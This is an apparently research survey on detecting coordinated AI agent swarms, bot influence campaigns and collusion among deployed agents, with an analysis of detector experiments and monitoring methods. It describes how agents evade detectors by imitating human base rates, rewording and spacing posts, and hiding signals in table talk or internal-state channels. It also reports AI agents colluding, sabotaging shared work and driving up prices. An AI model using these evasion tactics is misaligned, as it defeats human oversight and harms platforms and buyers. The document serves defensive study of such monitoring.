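A limit on how much a group of agents can do undetected is reassuring only if the group needs to do more than that to achieve its goal. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could nudge public debate almost invisibly over time, or tip people into action at the edges of social networks, where mobilization often begins. If opinion has tipping points, a small amount of activity at the right moment could have a large effect.

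Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and cite mixed evidence for them. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the cost and speed of human staff limited that campaign, and that it also aimed to spread distrust, which those measures would miss. The 2016 result therefore shows that a large campaign can fail, but it is little evidence of whether a
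small, adaptive one can work.

The answer also depends on what the group wants. 62 extra posts would hardly change a national debate, but 62 extra votes could decide an online poll. Inside a company, a single unauthorized payment might be enough. Statistical tests on rates are of little use against that kind of harm unless the action never happens innocently.

### Are agents too cheap for the limits to matter?

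*TeleTwin* puts the cost of writing political text in a consistent persona at nearly zero, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that one adversary could run thousands of personas. An operator could try to make up for the limits by adding agents.

The square-root law reduces the benefit of adding agents. In the example, going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the hidden excess from 62 actions to 616, a tenfold gain for a hundredfold increase in agents. This holds only if investigators can work out which 10,000 accounts to pool. If they can only judge accounts one at a time, the hidden excess grows in proportion to the number of agents.

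A more basic problem is that the law limits only the *excess* over the human rate. If humans share a link in 5% of their actions, 10,000 agents taking 200 actions each can match that rate and still share it 100,000 times. On a platform with a million equally active users, they would add 1% to the total number of shares.

Suppose each of these agents separately imitates a sincere supporter of some cause. They perform each action at the same rate as real supporters, and their actions need not depend on one another once the operator has set them up. The operator coordinates them only by choosing whom they imitate. The only behavioral trace is that the cause appears to have more supporters than it would without the agents, and investigators rarely know how many it would have.

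To find such a group, investigators would therefore need evidence of common control rather than behavioral similarity. Outsiders often cannot see that evidence, which includes shared devices and unusual connections.

### When human base rates drift

All of these calculations compare agents with people, and people's behavior is changing as they use AI. Schnell argues that neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution, and calls them "two moving families".

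At least on the web, the change is fast. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million web pages and corrected for AI-detector errors. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since January 2025, it has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. A human base rate that changed that quickly would shift by half a percentage point in about three weeks.

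If the true rate rose to 5.5% and investigators kept using the old rate of 5%, a typical group of 100 uncoordinated accounts would be 3.2 standard errors above the expected rate, the same as the coordinated group in the earlier example. A typical group of 10,000 would be 32 standard errors above it. Pooling reduces chance variation but does not correct a wrong baseline, so more data make the false result look more convincing.

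*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) shows the same effect over time in a simulation of insider threats. When ordinary users' behavior changed, as it might after a company merger, the change caused more false positives the longer it lasted.

People's judgment can drift as well. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit community whose members vote on whether posts are real or AI-generated. The odds that they mistook a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to recognize AI posts more often, so they had probably become more suspicious of all posts.

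A single correction for the whole internet would not fix this, because AI use varies widely across the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected part of the web and 27.5% in the least connected. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews estimates ranging from about 2.5% of Reddit posts to roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. These figures come from different periods and detectors, so part of the gap may not be real.

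It is less clear how much people's own habits have changed. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how people might pick up wording that models favor, then come to see it as a mark of AI and avoid it, which would reverse the drift. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) looked for changes in style between human-written research abstracts from 2020 and 2025 and found hardly any that held up. Style features separated the two years with an AUC of only 0.55, while changes in research topics were much more visible. But the 2025 sample contained only abstracts that a detector had confidently classified as human. This would tend to exclude people who had begun to write like AI, so the study may understate the drift.

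The dependence between people's actions can also change over time. If thousands of people ask the same assistant what to read or how to phrase a reply, their actions will become more alike without any coordination. The 0.25% overlap expected of two independent accounts would then be too low, and the pairwise test would start to flag pairs of strangers.

Investigators can reduce the problem by estimating rates and overlaps from current accounts instead of old data, so that the suspects and the comparison group have been through the same changes. But the comparison group may contain coordinated agents. If one account in 1,000 belongs to the coordinated group with a 5.5% rate, the estimated baseline barely moves from 5%. If one in five does, the baseline rises to 5.1%, and the coordinated group's apparent excess shrinks by a fifth. Sampling only people whose identities the platform has verified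 would avoid this, but people who agree to verification may not behave like those who don't.

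## Experiments with agents that imitate people

The case for mimicry assumes that AI agents can match human base rates. Experiments measure how closely they do and how much accuracy detectors lose as a result. The experiments differ in whether the detector can be trained on the agents' behavior, which matters because platforms can retrain their detectors.

### How realistic are language-model bots?

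Some detectors caught early language-model bots almost as well as older bots. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) tested two existing detectors and found that their F1 scores were only 0.03 and 0.05 lower on the language-model bots. The ChatGPT botnet in the Fox8-23 dataset was much better at evading detectors. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2024) report that classifiers for AI-written text could not tell its 1,140 accounts from people, although the accounts' coordination patterns exposed them. According to the 2023 version of the paper, Botometer gave the accounts scores near zero, meaning they looked human. The researchers found these accounts through tweets that accidentally revealed them as bots, so more careful botnets may be harder to detect.

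*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) had language models disguise known bots by editing their posts and changing whom they followed. The accuracy of two existing detectors fell by 10.9% and 7.7% on average, while that of an ensemble of language-model detectors fell by only 2.3%.

Bots trained to imitate people can still differ from them on simple averages. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a bot called EvoBot on real people's tweets and then against a detector. The final version's tweets averaged 176 characters, compared with 94 for people and 238 for the untrained model. EvoBot came closer to people on hashtags, which appeared in 15% of its tweets and 19% of theirs.

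In *TeleTwin*, the Telegram simulation, 100 agents each imitated a real channel. Telling the agents how often to forward messages did not work, as small changes in the prompt moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, compared with about 10% in the real channels. The researchers therefore set the rate outside the model. The agents devoted 52% of their messages to the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, while the real channels devoted 27%. When war broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the agents' daily messages about the conflicts roughly doubled, while those of the real channels rose more than tenfold. A simple classifier distinguished the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

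These bots ran on models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so current models may imitate people better. Still, the results show that bots can write fluently without matching human rates of behavior.

### Invented campaigns among real channels

*TeleTwin* also tested detectors on real data. To avoid doubtful labels, it added invented campaigns whose members the researchers knew. The data came from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the two conflicts between March and August 2025. Each campaign added five, ten or 20 channels. Every added channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts promoting an invented claim, such as a rumor that a humanitarian corridor would soon open. The researchers did not post any of this to Telegram.

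The researchers designed 20 campaigns, generated each one three times, and ran five detectors on them separately. The table gives average AUCs for some of the campaigns with ten channels.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
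| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague claims, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Same, but each channel used its own voice | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text, shared-link and synchrony detectors each worked only when the campaign left the corresponding trace, and otherwise performed at or below chance. An AUC of 0.41 means that genuine channels looked slightly more coordinated than the campaign, because some genuine channels post the same text as each other.

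Comparing wording was more robust, but its AUC fell to 0.63 for a campaign of only five channels. Comparing meaning gave an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 campaigns that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The campaigns that posted once a day were harder to find. The AUC for meaning was still 0.94 and 0.87, but precision among the ten top-ranked channels fell to 0.10 and 0.03. Each figure is an average over three versions of a campaign, so the three top-ten lists together contained three campaign channels in the first case and one in the second. Thirty channels picked at random would have included one or two.

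### Why a high AUC can go with useless precision

An AUC of 0.94 means that the average campaign channel outranks 94% of the 195 genuine channels, so about 12 genuine channels rank above it. If the same 12 rank above all ten campaign channels, the AUC is still 0.94, but the ten top-ranked channels are all genuine. At an AUC of 0.87, about 25 genuine channels outrank the average campaign channel.

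AUC averages over the whole ranking, so placing a campaign above the many channels that nobody would suspect raises a detector's score. But a moderator looks only at the top of the ranking, where the campaign appears among the genuine channels that most resemble one another.

We can estimate the score a campaign's channels would get from the detector's scoring formula. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties, where each tie is the number of matches with another channel, adjusted for how much both post. In a once-a-day campaign, each channel publishes 11 posts a day, one of them for the campaign. If that post matches the other members' campaign posts and nothing else matches, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 5/11, or 0.45. With four campaign posts a day, the channel publishes 14 posts in total and the score is 5 × 4/14, or 1.43.

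Genuine channels had a median score of 0.14 during one week in July, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. The once-a-day campaign would therefore fall among the highest-scoring tenth of genuine channels, while the four-a-day campaign would score well above them.

The problem grows with the size of the platform. At an AUC of 0.94, if there were 100,000 genuine channels, on average 6,000 of them would score higher than a campaign channel. A campaign of ten channels makes up about 5% of the channels in this experiment, but it would be very hard to find among that many genuine ones.

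Lowering the threshold catches more of a campaign's channels but also flags many genuine ones. For the campaign on which the detector had an AUC of 0.87, catching eight of the ten channels meant also flagging 16.6% of genuine channels, or about 32. Only about one in five flagged channels would then belong to the campaign.

Even the results that look perfect may not hold on a large platform. For campaigns that posted four times a day, catching 80% of the coordinated channels meant also flagging up to 0.3% of genuine ones. If one channel in 1,000 were coordinated, a 0.3% rate would mean that only about 21% of flagged channels were coordinated. A sample of 195 channels is also too small to measure such low rates accurately.

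### Which channels the detectors wrongly flagged

The errors fell unevenly on different political communities. At the threshold that caught 80% of the quietest campaign, comparing meaning wrongly flagged:

- 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels
- 29% of channels that compile open-source intelligence
- 27% of channels aligned with Iran
- 16% of pro-Russian channels
- 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels
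- none of the Israeli channels.

The detector that compared wording showed a different pattern of errors. During the June war, it wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. These percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels and the two tests used different campaigns and periods. But they show that one detector can often wrongly flag channels from a community that another detector rarely misjudges.

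*TeleTwin* attributes the errors to channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another. This is again the problem of tightly knit communities, and a null model based on all 195 channels would not correct it. If a platform lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns, most of the extra suspicion would fall on a few communities.

### The same detectors in a simulated population

The researchers then ran campaigns inside the simulation, where other agents could read and react to them. The ordinary population consisted of the 100 agents and 20 official or state-media channels whose real messages the simulation replayed. All the detectors failed. Comparing messages by meaning had perfectly detected a similar reworded campaign in the real data, but here its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. Catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary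 ones.

There are two possible reasons. The campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted their four campaign posts. The ordinary agents, which all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, were also more alike than real channels. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14.

The second reason matters much more. Campaign posts made up about 8% of each channel's output in the simulation, close to the 9% in the once-a-day campaigns. Comparing the meaning of posts still gave AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87 for those campaigns in the real data, so dilution cannot explain a fall to about 0.6.

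The simulated population may be a better guide than real Telegram to a forum made up mostly of AI agents. Agents on such a forum would probably vary more than the simulated ones, since their owners choose different models and instructions. But a detector that works on human discussions could still fail there, even if the coordinated agents didn't try to hide.

Some ordinary agents also took up the campaigns' claims. When the researchers let campaign posts appear in their feeds, between 10 and 15 of the ordinary channels in each run wrote posts of their own that restated a claim within a day. None did so when campaign posts stayed out of their feeds. (These were simulated channels, so the result does not tell us how often real ones would do the same.)

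*TeleTwin* warns that detectors are likely to mistake such channels for members of the campaign. The evidence for this is weak. In the runs with a reworded campaign, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated a claim, but it also flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so we would expect it to flag about eight of the 15 anyway. The concern is still reasonable, because a channel persuaded by a campaign will post things similar to the campaign's own posts.

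### What TeleTwin leaves open about combining signals

*TeleTwin* ran its five detectors separately, so it does not measure how well they would work in combination. Running them side by side would catch any operator who left at least one obvious trace. But against the reworded once-a-day campaigns, three of the five were close to chance, and including them in a combined score would mostly add noise. The two that still worked compare wording and meaning, which overlap heavily, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

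A different kind of signal, such as writing style, account history or login records, would be a more useful addition. The style classifier's AUC of 0.96 suggests that AI-written posts would have stood out among these channels. That advantage will shrink as genuine channels use AI to write, and it would not exist on a platform for AI agents.

### BotSim and GraphMind

Two other studies tested whether detectors that judge accounts one at a time can recognize more realistic bots. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,000 bots running on GPT-4o-mini with 1,907 real Reddit accounts. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphMind, whose agents form networks shaped like people's, and combines 1,000 of these agents with 1,000 real Twitter accounts.

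The table shows average accuracy across ten detectors that both studies used. The column for older bots gives Qiao and colleagues' results on TwiBot-20, a collection of ordinary Twitter bots. The GraphMind column is for the version that ran on the larger of two models.

| What the detector uses | Older bots | BotSim | GraphMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data, such as posting frequency (four detectors) | 84% | 75% | 69% |
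| Text (one detector) | 71% | 51% | 47% |
| Network, treating all links alike (two detectors) | 80% | 77% | 68% |
| Network, distinguishing kinds of links (three detectors) | 86% | 87% | 70% |

On BotSim, the text detector did worst. It was less accurate than labeling every account human, which would have been right 66% of the time. Detectors that distinguished kinds of links lost no accuracy. These bots wrote convincingly, but they could still be detected by how they interacted.

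The detectors were trained on BotSim's own bots, so the results show what these designs could learn from examples. Wang and colleagues showed with TRACE-Bot that a better design can learn more from the same dataset.

GraphMind seems to remove the advantage of using network data, but its results are not directly comparable with those for BotSim. Bu and colleagues say that they trained their detectors on TwiBot-22, another collection of older Twitter accounts, and tested them on each simulated botnet. However, their figures for BotSim are identical to those of Qiao and colleagues, who trained on BotSim itself. Testing a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on can reduce accuracy even when the bots are no more realistic. A detector that Kong and colleagues trained on TwiBot-22 data classified only 50% of accounts in TwiBot-20 correctly.

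A comparison within the GraphMind study is more convincing. When Bu and colleagues removed the two components that make the agents' links and interactions resemble people's, the three detectors in the last row averaged 86% instead of 70%. So realistic networks do seem to make these bots harder to detect. The exact numbers may be wrong, though, because three detectors have the same accuracy and F1 scores on EvoBot as on GraphMind's smaller version, which looks like a copying error.

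GraphMind also doesn't test the main idea behind Sybil detection. Its agents built links among themselves, which an operator can arrange at will, and the researchers added the human accounts afterwards, so no real person had to accept a request from a bot. Bu and colleagues note that a botnet often remains isolated from the wider network, however realistic its internal links are, and suggest looking for that isolation.

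### Bots that adapt to a fixed detector

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that had learned from being caught, unlike those in TeleTwin, BotSim and GraphMind. They used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where 86 of 225 recruits took an active part alongside 80 bots from four campaigns. The software controlling the bots had learned in simulation to spread opinions while avoiding an automated detector. A detector also ran on the live network and suspended the bots it caught.

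Other detectors, trained on older bots, performed close to chance. One labeled every account a bot and had a precision of 51%, so about half of the accounts in the test must have been bots, even though bots made up only 26% of accounts on the network.

Retraining on accounts from the experiment raised one detector's F1 from 0.56 to 0.72 and another's from 0.48 to 0.75. Labeling every account a bot scored 0.68, so the retrained detectors beat that baseline by only 0.04 and 0.07. The researchers tested them by cross-validation, so bots from the same campaigns were probably in both the training and test sets. The bots also had no chance to adapt to the retrained detectors.

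Participants' suspicions provided another weak signal. Of the accounts that participants reported exactly once, 47% were bots, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. For accounts with two reports, the share was 63% and the ratio about 4.8. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots.

Combining these reports with the detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone. This is encouraging evidence for combining different kinds of signals, since people and software probably notice different things. La Gatta and colleagues support this explanation by showing that people and the original detectors agreed only about half the time, about what chance would predict. But people would also agree about half the time with any detector that performs close to chance.

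### When bots and detectors both learn

In the EvoBot study, Kong and colleagues trained a bot and a detector against each other over four rounds. In each round, the detector retrained on tweets from the previous version of the bot, and the bot then trained to write tweets that the new detector would classify as human. The detector combined account data, text and follower links.

| Round | Detector's F1 against the bot from the same round |
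|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.55 |

The bot improved against the detector until the third round, after which the score barely changed. The detector was always tested on a bot one version newer than any it had seen, and a platform would usually be in the same position.

Retraining did raise the detector's F1 on the original bots from 0.42 to 0.56. Combining signals also helped, since F1 fell to 0.43 without the follower links and to 0.35 without the text. But the bot could change only its text, not its account data or links. An operator that could change all three might evade detection more often.

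*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) let agents change more of their behavior. It built the agents from the histories of real influence campaigns on Twitter. Each agent chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A detector combined the text, timing and spread of posts to decide, after each one, whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching.

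In nine versions of the experiment, the agents and detectors took turns training. In the tenth version, only the detector trained. Tian and Rizoiu then trained a final detector on the agents from all ten versions, starting with those that were easiest to catch. The table compares this final detector with one trained only on archived campaigns.

| | Trained on archived campaigns | Trained on adaptive agents |
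|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agents missed | 43% | 15% |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 12% | 10% |
| Agents missed after new agents trained against the detector | 52–81% | 18–23% |

The last row shows the harder test, because the new agents could adapt while the detector stayed fixed. The final detector still performed well, but the agents had only 100 rounds of training, and a patient operator could train them for longer.

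Even so, if one account in 1,000 were coordinated, a detector that caught 85% of coordinated accounts and flagged 10% of the others would be right about fewer than 1% of the accounts it flagged.

The study also found a conflict between evading detection and attracting engagement. Some agents were trained only to attract engagement, and the most successful version learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. A fixed detector's performance against such agents rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Agents that pursued both engagement and evasion lost part of their gain in evasion, 12 percentage points in two versions and 3 in another. This supports the argument that an agent's goal limits how closely it can imitate ordinary people. However, a model predicted the engagement, so we don't know how real users would have responded.

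### How network detectors did against adaptive agents

Tian and Rizoiu also tested existing detectors on agents that had learned to evade a different detector. One was the merged similarity network of Luceri and colleagues, which compares accounts across several kinds of behavior. Another, IOHunter, combines network data with a language model. A third, BERT, is a language model that classified accounts using only the text of their posts. Half of the accounts in each test were coordinated, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5.

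| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Three kinds of adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.88 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Merged similarity network | 0.89 | 0.54–0.73 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Final detector of Tian and Rizoiu | 0.91 | 0.78–0.87 |

The two network methods lost much of their accuracy but did better than using text alone. The final detector had an advantage because it had trained on these kinds of agents, which greatly improved its performance. On real campaigns from countries or organizations missing from its training data, however, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for IOHunter, an existing detector that combines signals and had never trained on adaptive agents. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

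The merged network's scores are probably weak evidence about groups that deliberately hide their coordination. Each agent learned to make its own account look ordinary, but training did not reward it for avoiding resemblance to the other agents, because the detector it trained against never compared agents with each other.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments answer different questions because they allow different parties to adapt.

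| Study | Who adapts to whom | Can the detector respond? | Are the ordinary accounts real? | Does it combine signals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TeleTwin* | Nobody | No | Yes in one test, mostly simulated in the other | No |
| Qiao and colleagues | Nobody | It trains once on the bots | Yes | In some detectors, for single accounts |
| Bu and colleagues | Agents learn human networks, not a detector's weaknesses | No | Yes, added afterwards | In some detectors, for single accounts |
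| La Gatta and colleagues | Bots adapt to one detector | It retrains once, after the experiment | Yes, as live participants | Yes, including people's reports |
| Kong and colleagues | Bot and detector adapt to each other | Yes, for four rounds | Yes, from an archive | Yes, for single accounts |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Agents and detectors adapt to each other | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, from an archive | Yes, for single accounts |

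Two of these studies, by Kong and colleagues and by Tian and Rizoiu, let agents adapt over repeated rounds to a detector that combines several kinds of evidence about a single account. None of the six studies has a group of agents repeatedly adapt to a detector that combines evidence about how the group's members relate to one another.

The outcome of such an experiment is hard to predict. The agents would have to match ordinary rates and also hide their dependence on one another, but agents that train together could learn to divide the work in ways that leave little similarity to measure.

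A fair test would need real ordinary accounts, a realistic proportion of agents, and a measure of whether the campaign still achieved its goal. Without that last measure, agents that escaped detection by abandoning the campaign would count as successful.

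## Monitoring deployments of many AI agents

Most of the detectors described so far look for fake people among real ones. A company that runs several hundred agents has a different problem, because every account is automated and most agents should be working together. In a marketplace where agents trade for different owners, every account is also automated, but most agents should be competing. The company and the marketplace's operator can both collect evidence that an outsider studying X or Facebook lacks.

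### What carries over from social platforms

Methods from social media rest on four assumptions, which hold to different degrees in the three settings:

| Assumption | Public platform | Agent platform | Operator's own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to honest parties are hard to get | Partly. Some people accept strangers, and following someone rarely needs consent. | Rarely. Agents may accept every request. Payments between different owners are an exception. | No. The workflow determines most links. |
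| Uncoordinated accounts act independently | Roughly, after allowing for news and close communities | Weakly. Agents share models, schedules and instructions. | No. Agents share goals and often memory. |
| Human base rates are stable | Less and less, as people use AI | Not applicable. Agents' rates change with their software. | Not applicable, but the operator knows when it changes the software. |
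| Each person has one account | Often, though Sybil operators break the rule | No. Owners on Moltbook had 88 agents on average. | No. One operator owns every agent. |

The independence assumption fails most badly inside a company, where a null model based on unrelated agents would flag almost every pair. The company can instead compare pairs that do the same jobs. If it runs 50 identical teams, each with a purchasing agent and an invoicing agent, it can look for a pair that exchanges far more messages than the other 49. Some pair will always exchange the most messages, so to be suspicious, the same pair would have to stand out repeatedly or on another signal too.

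Changes in base rates are easier to handle in a company than on a public platform. Before switching models, the company can run the same tasks on the old and new models and measure how the agents' usual behavior differs.

Common ownership is still useful evidence on an agent platform if the owner has hidden it. Inside a company it means nothing.

### What an operator can see

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that operators log three kinds of records: messages between agents, with their times and routes; actions such as bids and tool calls; and every read and write in shared memory. Records of reads are especially useful. If an agent writes a discount code to shared memory and ten others later use it, the log shows which of the ten read the code there before using it.

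These records are often in separate systems. Stanley's *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era* describes attackers who try to take over customers' accounts by sending many requests to a company's support desk. Each request tests a different exception to the rules and looks like an ordinary customer's problem. To see the pattern, the company has to connect support tickets with login records and account changes, which requires consistent names for users, actions and stages of a request. Most companies keep logs for debugging single exchanges, and these are hard to connect later.

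An operator can also see outcomes, such as whether the agents completed their work and who benefited. An operator that hosts the model itself can record the model's internal states, which are the numbers the network computes while producing each word. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface usually cannot see them. Three studies from 2026 test how much outcomes and internal states reveal.

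### Measuring collusion by the loss to the common goal

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared task, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. Each agent controlled some of the decisions, and the team's score was the sum of its members' scores. Because the researchers knew the scoring rule, they could calculate how far a team fell short of the best possible score, which they call regret.

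They also calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. Suppose two agents secretly work together. If each of them could have gained one more point, and every other agent could have gained four, the pair has a "coalition advantage" of three points.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. In one version the two agents had ordinary instructions, and in the other they were told to maximize their joint score. Another language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

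| Number of models (out of 19) | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximize their joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 | 15 |

The evidence is thin for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude without being told to. If the private channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would go up about a third of the time, and 15 or more would go up 1% of the time. Two agents that can talk more may also simply divide the work better. For example, in one private message from this version, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner choose another to "avoid duplicates".

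Some agents wrote plans to collude but then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the message and action measures was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to collude, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero in such a small sample. An operator that reads only messages or checks only outcomes would therefore miss some cases.

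Monitoring for losses to the common goal also detects only some kinds of collusion. In the hospital task, normal teams had a regret of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups that tried to damage the team's result raised this to between 0.16 and 0.30 if they included the agent that allocated supplies. When groups with that agent tried to benefit themselves instead, regret stayed in the normal range, so an alarm based on the team's regret would not have detected them, even though they usually gained an advantage over the other agents.

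Coalition advantage can reveal coordinated groups, but the researchers already knew who the members were. Some of the 161,700 possible groups of three among 100 agents will have a large advantage by chance, so an operator would first need another signal, such as unexplained messages, to pick out candidates. The operator would also need an explicit scoring rule, which few real jobs have. Most of the experiments used teams built on a single model, so the results may not hold for teams that mix models.

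### Reading collusion from internal states

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for signs of collusion in the internal states of AI models. They built committees of four agents that discussed a question and voted. In half of the runs, two members first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses an agent's internal state to score how much it resembles a colluder.

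A monitor has to combine the scores into one judgment about the group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would give 1.9 − 0.3, or 1.6. Other methods compare the agents' internal states directly. The best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one shows signs of it, and no method was best across all models and tasks.

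The researchers trained the probes only on the committee discussions, then tested them on blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and hid the count in casual table talk so that its partner knew how much to bet. The best method reached an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four models. A language model that read the transcripts identified only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even when given examples of the committee discussions.

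Six other kinds of collusion, including sabotaging a code review and driving up a stock price, were harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. If one run in 100 involved collusion, 28% of the runs it flagged would be real cases, but that share would fall to about 4% if only one run in 1,000 did.

Even the 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. The test had only 36 honest runs of these six kinds, so in practice 1% means no false alarms in 36 runs. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would also raise none in 36 runs about one time in 20.

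The probes may also have learned to recognize instructions to collude rather than collusion. In a further test, a bug kept pairs of agents from sending each other enough of their work to check it, but some approved it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusion, and the agents mentioned coordinating in only two of them. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgment rather than colluding.

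Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over many interactions, though they have not yet tested this. Each pair of agents starts with a score of 1. After every interaction, the monitor multiplies the score by a number that averages no more than 1 if the agents are not colluding. The chance that an innocent pair's score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, 100 independent repetitions of an ordinary test with a 1% false-positive rate would have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent pair at least once.

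If each interaction doubled a colluding pair's score, the score would pass 100 after seven interactions. An operator watching all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents would need a higher threshold, because a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 4,950 would reduce this to at most one, and a colluding pair would reach it after 13 interactions. But these limits on false alarms hold only if the null model is correct. If two innocent agents looked slightly suspicious in every interaction because they shared a model, and each interaction multiplied their score by 1.1, the score would pass 100 after 49 interactions.

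### An auction with a hidden channel

Agents can also pass their internal states directly to one another instead of writing text. This is faster and uses less computation, but the transcript doesn't show what they exchanged. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such channels and tests it in simulated auctions where some bidders formed a cartel to keep prices down.

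The monitor checks three things:

- whether the state that one agent sent is unusual compared with ordinary messages
- whether it made the receiver bid lower than in a matched run where the monitor blocked the message or replaced it with an ordinary one
- whether it contains features that are rare in ordinary messages.

A case must pass each check before the next one counts. The monitor learns only from ordinary messages, so it needs no examples of collusion. The table shows the average AUC when the two agents ran on the same model and when they ran on different models.

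| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Effect on the bid | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Rare features | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three, added up | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| All three, one after another | 0.993 | 0.854 |

Applying the checks one after another worked far better than any single check. Adding the checks together barely helped when the agents shared a model, and did worse than checking the effect alone when they used different models. So the gain came from how Kaur and colleagues combined the signals, not just from having more of them.

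The test was easier than real monitoring would be. The cartel used one fixed signal, which the researchers had designed to produce low bids, and they told the receiver to expect a private message and work out its strategic intent. In some of the colluding cases, the agents conspired in plain text. Most importantly, the check for an effect on the bid needs a matched run for comparison. An operator that can replay a decision can produce this run, which makes the check a form of intervention test, but replaying takes extra computing and an operator can't do it with another company's agents.

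In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, the check for an effect scored a perfect 1.00 in every setting and the full monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.00, so combining signals added nothing. Kaur and colleagues also report that the monitor had to inspect very few exchanges, for example 20 with 100 bidders and a cartel of 20, when 9,900 sender-receiver combinations were possible. But only cartel members exchanged private messages in this test. An operator that doesn't know who is in the cartel would have to check everyone's messages.

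### Monitoring across organizations

These three methods become harder to use once agents belong to different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by who can set the rules. One organization governs every agent in a company's own deployment, several organizations agree on common rules in a shared marketplace, and no central authority governs the agents on the open internet.

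Internal states are usually available only to whoever hosts the model. A marketplace could require its members to run monitors on their own agents, but a company profits when its agents raise prices together, so it has little reason to look for this. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that marketplace agreements require members to run agent-level monitoring and share the results. Competitors have no common score, so the marketplace would have to measure the harm to buyers instead.

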